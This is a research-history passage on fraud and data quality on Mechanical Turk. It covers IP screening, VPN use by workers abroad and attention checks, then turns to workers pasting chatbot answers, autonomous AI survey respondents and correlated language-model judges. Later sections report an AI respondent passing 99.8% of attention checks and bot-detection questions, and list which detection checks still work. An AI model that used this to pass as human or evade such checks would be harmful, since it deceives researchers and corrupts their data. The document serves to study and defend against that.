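Survey software gets a respondent's coordinates by looking up their IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. The lookup is imprecise, so two honest workers in the same city can easily get the same coordinates.

In Ryan's data, 570 responses had unique coordinates, 233 had none and 294 shared theirs with at least one other response. Only 68 of those 294 came from the suspicious Buffalo location. Responses whose coordinates appeared just twice had a fairly low failure rate on the sorting test, so deleting every repeat would probably have removed many genuine responses.

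Responses with unique coordinates weren't necessarily honest either. Twenty people outside the Buffalo group also left "good" or "nice" as their only comment, and they too were disproportionately 30-year-old men. In one of the surveys by Kennedy and colleagues, 23% of the people hiding their location had unique coordinates, and they failed quality checks about as often as those with shared coordinates.

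TurkPrime had better data because it could follow workers across studies. In the company's September 18 report, *After the Bot Scare*, Moss and Litman traced about 60 suspicious locations to server farms, buildings full of computers that people can use remotely. A worker abroad could connect through one, usually with a virtual private network (VPN) or a rented virtual server, to appear to be in the United States and take surveys meant for US residents.

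TurkPrime also sold protection against the problem it was investigating. In August it had launched two blocking tools, which its September report recommended. The tool that blocked known suspicious locations was free, but the one that blocked every repeated location was part of a paid package, which in January had cost $7 for a hundred surveys at a dollar each. The paid tool was also cruder, and TurkPrime acknowledged that it might block honest workers who shared a library or an internet provider. The company's commercial interest makes other researchers' investigations more valuable, though it doesn't make TurkPrime's findings wrong.

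### Bots or people abroad

Moss and Litman emailed a survey invitation to 560 workers who had submitted more than 80% of their HITs through server farms. Just over 140 took the survey, as did 100 other workers for comparison. Everyone in both groups passed a CAPTCHA, a test that is easy for people and hard for software, and left blank a "honeypot", an extra answer box that people could not see but a simple program would have filled in.

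Most of the server-farm workers failed a four-question English test that 96% of the comparison group passed. When asked to name the vegetable in a picture, 89% of the server-farm workers wrote "brinjal", while 95% of the comparison group wrote "eggplant". The server-farm workers also took nearly twice as long, which would be odd if they were programs built to earn money quickly.

This is good evidence that those who replied were human and that many were Indian. It is weaker evidence that there were no bots, because an unattended account would be less likely to respond to an email. A worker could also solve the CAPTCHA by hand and use a form-filling program for the other questions.

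Other surveys found few signs of fully automatic bots. Kennedy and colleagues put a CAPTCHA at the end of a survey that 576 people completed, and only six others left there. Even if all six were bots, they were about 1% of those who reached the CAPTCHA. Nobody left at the CAPTCHA in their second, larger survey. *The Bots Ruining Social Science Are Not Bots at All*, which reports four studies over five years, also attributes most bad data to people outside the United States.

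The best-supported explanation is therefore that people abroad were responsible, though some of them probably used software or several accounts to work faster. Ryan's data suggest that one source was behind many accounts, while Kennedy and colleagues' analysis of connection times and internet providers suggests that many different people were involved. Both could be true if many people each ran a few accounts.

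### Screening by IP address

To find out how long this had been going on, Kennedy and colleagues checked 38 of their own surveys from 2013 to 2018, with 24,930 respondents. They looked up each IP address in IP Hub, a commercial database that flags connections through server farms and similar services. In the summer and autumn of 2018, about 20% of respondents had a foreign or hidden address. The figure had already been above 15% in April 2015, so the alarm in August 2018 arose partly because researchers had started looking.

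Nobody could see where the respondents who hid their location were. Among those with visible foreign addresses, about 18% were in Venezuela and 12% in India. The Monkey Cage linked the Venezuelan workers to their country's economic collapse, with inflation heading towards a million percent. These figures are compatible with TurkPrime's evidence about India, which came from people who hid their location.

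A hidden address is not proof of fraud, since some Americans use VPNs for privacy. Kennedy and colleagues therefore compared the groups in two surveys of their own, in August and September 2018:

| Measure | Ordinary US address | Hidden address | Visible foreign address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed at least one of five quality checks, August | 2.8% | 23.9% | 32.0% |
| Failed at least one of five quality checks, September | 8.6% | 48.2% | 31.9% |
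| Passed both instructed answers, September | 58.7% | 31.1% | 41.0% |
| Correlation between party and ideology, August | 0.86 | 0.45 | 0.44 |

The test in the last row would be hard to game, because Americans who call themselves liberal usually prefer the Democrats, and someone guessing on both questions won't reproduce that pattern as strongly. People with hidden addresses also spent 135 seconds on four questions about US politics, while ordinary respondents spent 30, presumably because those with hidden addresses were looking up the answers.

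The instructed answers were a poor substitute for checking addresses. Keeping only people who passed both in September would have cut the share with flagged addresses from 26.9% to 17.3%, but it would have removed about 435 people with ordinary US addresses along with some 260 with flagged ones.

Screening by IP address also risked excluding good respondents, because three quarters of those who hid their addresses in August had passed every quality check. In October, Kennedy and colleagues tested a version that blocked people at the start of the survey and warned them to turn off any VPN. It stopped 85 of the 406 workers who tried to enter. Only one complained, which the researchers took as a sign that they had blocked few people wrongly. This is weak evidence, because a blocked worker had lost a minute at most and could choose another HIT.

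A separate team surveyed 2,000 workers in August 2018, 1,503 in June 2020 and 409 in July 2020. They checked for foreign, duplicated and blacklisted IP addresses and asked about rare traits, such as belonging to a gang, having an artificial limb or sleeping more than ten hours a night. They counted anyone who reported two or more of these traits as probably insincere. Every worker who was given a CAPTCHA passed it.

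The first and last of these surveys both required a 95% approval rate, so they are the fairest comparison. Suspicious addresses fell from about 20% of responses to 10%. Between the two surveys, Amazon began requiring identification from US workers and acted against sites where people traded accounts. But insincere answers rose from 6% to 21%, and a fifth of respondents in July 2020 claimed to have an artificial limb.

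Overall, the share of doubtful responses barely changed, from 25% to 27%. The July 2020 figure rises to 35% if it includes people who wrote the day before the month or did not write a date, but some of them were probably immigrants used to writing the day first. The "insincere" group also mixes people who were joking with people who clicked "yes" without reading, because their answers look the same. Among workers who reported more than 1,000 completed HITs, only about 10% of responses were doubtful by the broadest measure, so experience was a useful filter even though it selected people who knew the usual checks.

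By December 2020, suspicious respondents could get past most closed questions. Ryan and Krupnikov ran another survey, this time using TurkPrime's location blocking, and 28 of the 300 respondents gave strange answers to the open questions. One answered "Sunday" when asked for the most important meal of the day. All 28 picked "eggplant" from a list of four names, and 26 passed the check that required two ticks. The eggplant test was easier than in 2018, when workers had to type the name themselves, but guessing is very unlikely to explain 28 correct answers.

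The address databases did little better. IP Hub flagged one of the 28, and four databases together flagged 11. The location blocking had probably already removed the cases that were easy to detect. Ryan recommended open-ended questions and advised researchers to keep changing them so that workers could not prepare.

### What bad respondents did to the results

For *An MTurk Crisis*, Chmielewski and Kucker (2020) collected data in four waves before, during and after the summer of 2018. As more participants failed the validity checks, a widely used personality questionnaire became less reliable and some well-established findings failed to replicate.

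The arithmetic shows how an effect can disappear. Suppose a message raises support for a policy from 40% to 48% among people who read it, and a quarter of respondents say "yes" half the time whatever they see. Measured support is then

- without the message: 0.75 × 40 + 0.25 × 50 = 42.5%
- with the message: 0.75 × 48 + 0.25 × 50 = 48.5%

A true effect of 8 points appears as 6. To detect the smaller effect as reliably, the researcher needs about 1.8 times as many respondents (1/0.75²).

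Real data fit this fairly well. In the August 2018 survey by Kennedy and colleagues, 16.7% of respondents had flagged addresses, and they reacted to the experiment's treatments only 28% as strongly as the other respondents. The effects in the full sample should therefore have been 88% as large as those among the other respondents (0.833 + 0.167 × 0.28), and they were 87% as large. The loss was too small to change the experiment's conclusions. In the June 2020 survey, where 38% of responses were doubtful, the loss was 28%.

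Careless answers can also make unrelated traits look correlated. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 respondents answer honestly and the other 100 pick "yes" or "no" at random for each question. If 1% of the honest respondents belong to a gang, 1% have an artificial limb, and the two are unrelated, the honest group will include about nine gang members, nine people with artificial limbs and almost nobody with both. In the careless group, about 50 will report belonging to a gang, 50 will report having an artificial limb, and 25 will report both.

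The survey then has 59 apparent gang members, and 42% of them report an artificial limb, compared with under 4% of everyone else. Careless respondents produced essentially all of the 0.39 correlation between the two answers. More respondents of the same kind would make the false result look more certain.

Randomized experiments have some protection against this. Random assignment puts careless respondents into both groups in about equal numbers, so they usually hide an effect instead of creating a false one. Researchers can lose that protection by deleting people who fail an attention check given after the treatment. If a long, dull message makes impatient people stop reading, they fail the check and disappear from the group that saw the message, while similar people stay in the other group. The two groups then differ in patience as well as in what they read. Kennedy and colleagues gave this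 as one reason to screen by IP address, which the treatment cannot change.

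## 2020 to 2026: answers written by language models, and the closure

Many researchers dealt with the bad data by recruiting elsewhere. Prolific, a British company, ran its own pool of participants for academic studies. TurkPrime, renamed CloudResearch, kept using Mechanical Turk's workers but vetted them and blocked those who gave bad data. Both companies stood to gain if Mechanical Turk looked bad, and their employees produced much of the evidence that its data was poor.

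### Comparisons with Prolific and CloudResearch

*Data quality of platforms and panels for online behavioral research* (Peer, Rothschild and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies with about 4,000 people from Mechanical Turk, Prolific, CloudResearch and the commercial panels Qualtrics and Dynata. The studies measured attention, comprehension, honesty and reliability. Prolific did best, and people on Mechanical Turk were more likely to behave dishonestly than those on Prolific or CloudResearch. Peer and colleagues later corrected an error that affected only women in the second study's honesty measure, and reached the same conclusion.

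Three of the five authors worked for Prolific, and a fourth, David Rothschild, has also advised it. *Reply to MTurk, Prolific or panels?* (2021) pointed out that an early draft said using other platforms "appears to reflect a market failure". CloudResearch objected that the researchers had switched off its quality tools and so had in effect sampled Mechanical Turk twice. That is a fair complaint about CloudResearch's ranking, but it gives no reason to rank Mechanical Turk higher.

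Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, who worked at universities rather than for any of the companies, found much the same in *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (2023). People on Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely to pass attention checks, follow instructions, remember earlier information and have a unique location. Each high-quality respondent cost $1.90 on Prolific, $2.00 on CloudResearch, $4.36 on Mechanical Turk and $8.17 on Qualtrics, so Mechanical Turk's low prices were misleading.

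In *A Front Row Seat to the Data Quality Crisis in Online Research*, Moss reports that about 65,000 of the 165,000 Mechanical Turk workers vetted by CloudResearch, or 39%, gave junk data. A small minority of workers did most of the HITs, so the share of junk answers in a typical study could have been quite different.

### The summarizing task of 2023

ChatGPT, released in November 2022, gave workers a quick way to produce text that looked careful. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West paid 44 Mechanical Turk workers $1 per summary, around June 1, 2023, to condense medical abstracts into about 100 words, which is slow work that a language model could easily do for them.

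To detect model use, the researchers trained a classifier on summaries that people had written before ChatGPT existed and on 320 that ChatGPT wrote for the purpose. It told the two apart with 99% accuracy. Of the workers' 46 summaries, it rated 21 (46%) as more likely than not to be machine-written, and 15 (33%) as more than 98% likely. The published range of 33% to 46% therefore reflects only the choice of cutoff. Including sampling error widens it to 20% to 61%.

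They checked the classifier against a record of each worker's keystrokes. Workers had typed only five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human. This is weak evidence, because a classifier that wrongly flagged one human summary in five would still label all five correctly 33% of the time. The pasted summaries are better evidence. The classifier flagged ten of the thirteen that shared less than a tenth of their text with the original abstract as model-written.

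The bigger limitation is that the estimate comes from a writing task. A worker has much less reason to open ChatGPT to answer a yes/no question than to write 100 words on breast cancer, so the estimate is weak evidence of how often workers use it for labelling.

In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) repeated the task on Prolific in July. They estimated that 33% to 35% of 168 summaries were machine-written, so the problem was not limited to Mechanical Turk. One of the authors worked for Prolific. In a second experiment with 720 people, directly asking them not to use a model and showing the abstract as an image cut the estimated share from 27.6% to 15.9%.

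The machine-written summaries kept more of the abstracts' essential keywords than the human-written ones (40% against 31%), but they were also more alike. The task came from a study of how people lose information when they summarize, so the machine-written summaries were useless for it, though they would have suited a requester who only wanted good summaries.

### Mechanical Turk in 2025

For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin gave the same five-minute survey about drones and privacy to 49 people on Mechanical Turk and 50 on Prolific in July and August 2025. They suspected respondents of using a language model if they copied the survey's text and pasted in a longer passage from elsewhere, pasted as many times as there were open questions, or admitted using AI. These rules flagged 83.7% of the Mechanical Turk respondents and 8% of those on Prolific.

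The difference is far too large to be due to chance, but 83.7% is not a reliable figure for the whole site, because nobody knew for certain which answers a model had written. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk respondents had closely related IP addresses, so a few groups may have run many of the 49 accounts.

### What the earlier checks still detected

All of the Mechanical Turk workers in this survey had approval rates above 98% and at least 100 approved HITs. The approval rate therefore detected very little, which makes sense, since a requester is unlikely to reject a fluent answer. The other checks fared differently:

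- Gold questions and qualification tests still measure whether answers are right. A requester who only needs correct labels may not care that a model passed. But if the worker uses a model for the test and clicks at random afterwards, the test predicts nothing.
- Instructed answers, impossible items and comprehension questions are easy for a capable model. They can still catch a person who pastes the open answers and clicks carelessly through the rest. Only 67% of suspected model users passed Xu and Malkin's comprehension question, against 91% of the others.
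- Consistency checks have the same weakness. A model that can see the whole survey can keep its age and year of birth consistent, while a careless person may not.
- Cultural checks no longer show where someone lives, because a worker anywhere can ask a model what Americans call the vegetable in a picture.
- Open questions, which Ryan had recommended, became the easiest part to hand over. Unusual ones still gave clues. Asked whom they would like to have dinner with, 16 of 46 suspected users named a scientist or technologist, often Alan Turing, compared with one of the other respondents. The clue lasts only until models or prompts change.
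- Minimum completion times did not help. Suspected users took a median of 607 seconds and the others 372, though this difference could be chance.
- CAPTCHAs fail completely against this method, because a person is there to solve them.
- IP addresses still reveal related accounts and some foreign workers, since they do not depend on who wrote the answer. They reveal nothing about an American with one account and a chatbot.

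The comparisons between suspected model users and other respondents have a serious flaw, because the two groups came mostly from different sites. By the reported percentages, 41 of the 46 suspected users came from Mechanical Turk, while 145 of the other 153 respondents came from Prolific. Failures on the comprehension questions may therefore reflect the site as much as the use of a model.

Recording copy and paste events was the most useful new check, and it worked better than blocking them. When Xu and Malkin disabled pasting for another 51 Mechanical Turk workers, 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" to a question about data policy. Keystroke data was also missing from 14% of responses, perhaps because those workers had disabled the recording script.

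### Surveys with no human respondent

In *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, Westwood (2025) tested an AI respondent that completed surveys by itself, without a person pasting in answers from ChatGPT. It passed 99.8% of attention checks and also got past logic puzzles and questions designed to expose machines, so passing such checks is no longer evidence that a respondent is human.

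The number of such respondents is a separate question. In *Reply to Westwood*, Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) argued that completing one survey from a link is much easier than maintaining a believable account on a platform that tracks identities, devices and past behavior. They also objected that Westwood had withheld the code. The journal, PNAS, rejected their reply, and they published it themselves. One of the five authors worked for Prolific, and Rothschild had advised the company.

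In a 2026 preprint funded by Prolific, Andrew Gordon of Prolific and colleagues then tried to count AI respondents. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, their detector flagged under 1% of about 4,800 responses from twelve companies, but about 16% of 400 from Mechanical Turk. In tests it had flagged all 125 surveys completed by AI and none of the 124 completed by people. With only 124 people tested, the false-alarm rate could still be about 2%, enough to explain all the flagged responses from the twelve companies but not all of those from Mechanical Turk.

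The flagged responses were inconsistent and showed poor comprehension, but the chatbots Gordon's team ran on the same survey did better than people on nearly every measure. Gordon concluded that the flagged responses probably came from old-fashioned scripts. This also explains why 16% is compatible with Xu and Malkin's 83.7%, which counted people who pasted.

Westwood had declined to join the study, and noted that Prolific had a financial interest in the result and had not let outsiders test the detector. Each side has withheld something the other would need to check its claims. The best reading for now is that AI respondents are capable but were still rare on most platforms, though they could quickly become more common.

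Surprisingly, ordinary commercial agents also rarely concealed the use of AI. In February 2026 Xu and Malkin told agents from Google, Anthropic and Perplexity to fill out their surveys. Google's agent refused all 90 times. The other two completed 63 surveys and reported using AI in 61 of them. Someone building an agent to cheat would presumably remove that behavior.

### Five votes from one model

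Answers pasted from a language model can make majority votes less accurate even when the model is as accurate as the workers. Five independent workers who are each right 80% of the time reach 94% accuracy by majority vote. If all five paste the same answer from one model that is right 80% of the time, the vote is also right 80% of the time.

The Dawid–Skene model, which estimates workers' error rates from their agreement, makes this worse. Suppose that three accounts paste from that model and two honest, independent workers are also right 80% of the time, with two equally common classes. The three copies always agree, so they win every first-round vote. Measured against those labels, each copy is right 100% of the time. An honest worker matches them only when both are right or both are wrong:

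$$0.8 \times 0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.68$$

The honest workers therefore get an estimated accuracy of 68%. Further rounds change nothing, because the labels stay the same.

Gold questions fix only part of this. With enough of them, the requester learns that all five accounts are right 80% of the time, but the formula still treats the three copies as independent. When the copies give one answer and the two honest workers give the other, the formula favors the copies' answer by 4³ to 4², or four to one. Counting the copies as one account would instead favor the honest workers' answer by 4² to 4, also four to one.

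The requester can find the copies by checking which gold questions each pair of workers both get wrong. Two workers who are each 80% accurate and err independently should both miss about 4 questions in 100, while two copies miss the same 20.

### Dawid–Skene models with language models as the workers

By 2025 many researchers were skipping the workers and asking several language models to label or judge items directly. Different models are not exact copies, but they share training data and make many of the same mistakes. If *n* models' errors have an average correlation of ρ, they provide about as much information as

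$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine models from seven families on whether one sentence follows from another, the task that Snow and colleagues had given to workers. The average correlation was 0.39, so the nine models were worth 2.2 independent votes. Kohli also tried three other data sets:

| Task | Majority vote | Dawid–Skene | Best single model | Predicted for independent models |
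|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 72.0% | 70.7% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| The same question, other sentences | 77.7% | 77.6% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| Which explanation fits the story? | 88.7% | 89.5% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| Which of two replies is better? | 92.7% | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

The Dawid–Skene model made almost no difference. Choosing the best single language model did better on three of the four tasks, but a requester needs known answers to tell which model is best. On the first three tasks, the "correct" answer was the majority view of 100 people. Kohli chose to include many items on which people disagreed, so some of the errors the models shared may be reasonable readings.

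Better models do not necessarily make more independent mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found that the errors of ten judges built from five small open models had an average correlation of 0.21, which made the ten equivalent to 3.5 independent judges. Three leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made them equivalent to only 1.4 independent judges.

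Some studies assume that language models' errors are independent. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) describes a Dawid–Skene model that combines labels from two language models and uses 400 human labels to set its starting values. If both language models make the same mistake on an item outside those 400, there is no third label to reveal the error.

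Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, addressed a different weakness, the number of error rates to estimate. On a five-point scale, the Dawid–Skene model's confusion matrix has 25 entries for each judge, while Ahn's method uses five numbers. With 1,600 news summaries, the two methods correlated almost equally well with human ratings (0.556 and 0.555). With 50 summaries, Ahn's method reached 0.550 and the Dawid–Skene model 0.529, barely above a plain average. Ahn's method still treats judges as independent once the item's quality is fixed, so it does not remove shared errors.

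Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, tackled those directly. For each true class *y*, their model gives a set of votes the probability

$$P(J \mid y) \propto \exp\Big(\sum_j h_j^{(y)} J_j + \sum_{j<k} W_{jk}^{(y)} J_j J_k\Big)$$

Here *J<sub>j</sub>* is 1 if judge *j* votes "yes" and 0 otherwise, *h* describes each judge's tendency to vote "yes", and *W* describes how strongly each pair tends to vote "yes" together. If every *W* is zero, the judges are independent. Across six language models, this method raised accuracy from a weighted vote's 82% to 90% on relevance, 72% to 79% on toxic comments and 61% to 68% on summaries.

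Kohli argued that no weighting scheme can recover a third independent vote from such correlated judges. These gains suggest that this conclusion is too broad, because the way judges agree can be evidence about the label. But the method needs many items, since even six judges form fifteen pairs to estimate for each class.

Hossain and colleagues recommended using a small set of trusted answers to find shared mistakes and choose a voting rule. On eight outside data sets, their procedure always chose plain majority voting, so it is more useful as a safeguard than as a way to improve results.

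### The closure

By early July 2026, Amazon had announced that Mechanical Turk would accept no new customers from July 30 (Wheatley 2026, *Amazon's Mechanical Turk service now on life support*). Amazon announced the full closure on August 25. Only some workers and requesters saw the banner announcing it, and an email followed two days later (Kauffman 2026, *Mechanical Turk is Closing. The Workers Who Built AI Are Still Here*). The site closed permanently on September 30.

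In the banner, Amazon said only that it had made the decision "following an assessment". The Next Web's *Amazon is closing Mechanical Turk, the human workforce it sold as AI* (2026) mentioned the closure alongside the 2023 estimate, which it described as up to 46% of the site's workers using AI. That estimate came from 46 summaries, which are weak support for a claim about the site's whole workforce. Krista Pawloski, a worker and Turkopticon organizer, described years of decline as Amazon invested less and workers moved to competitors. Amazon cited neither bad data nor this decline as a reason for the closure.

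The closure also affected two other Amazon services. Companies used SageMaker Ground Truth to label training data and Augmented AI to have people review a model's outputs. From September 30, neither service offered Mechanical Turk workers as an option. Requesters had until October 30 to approve or reject the last HITs, according to Amazon Mechanical Turk's closure FAQ.
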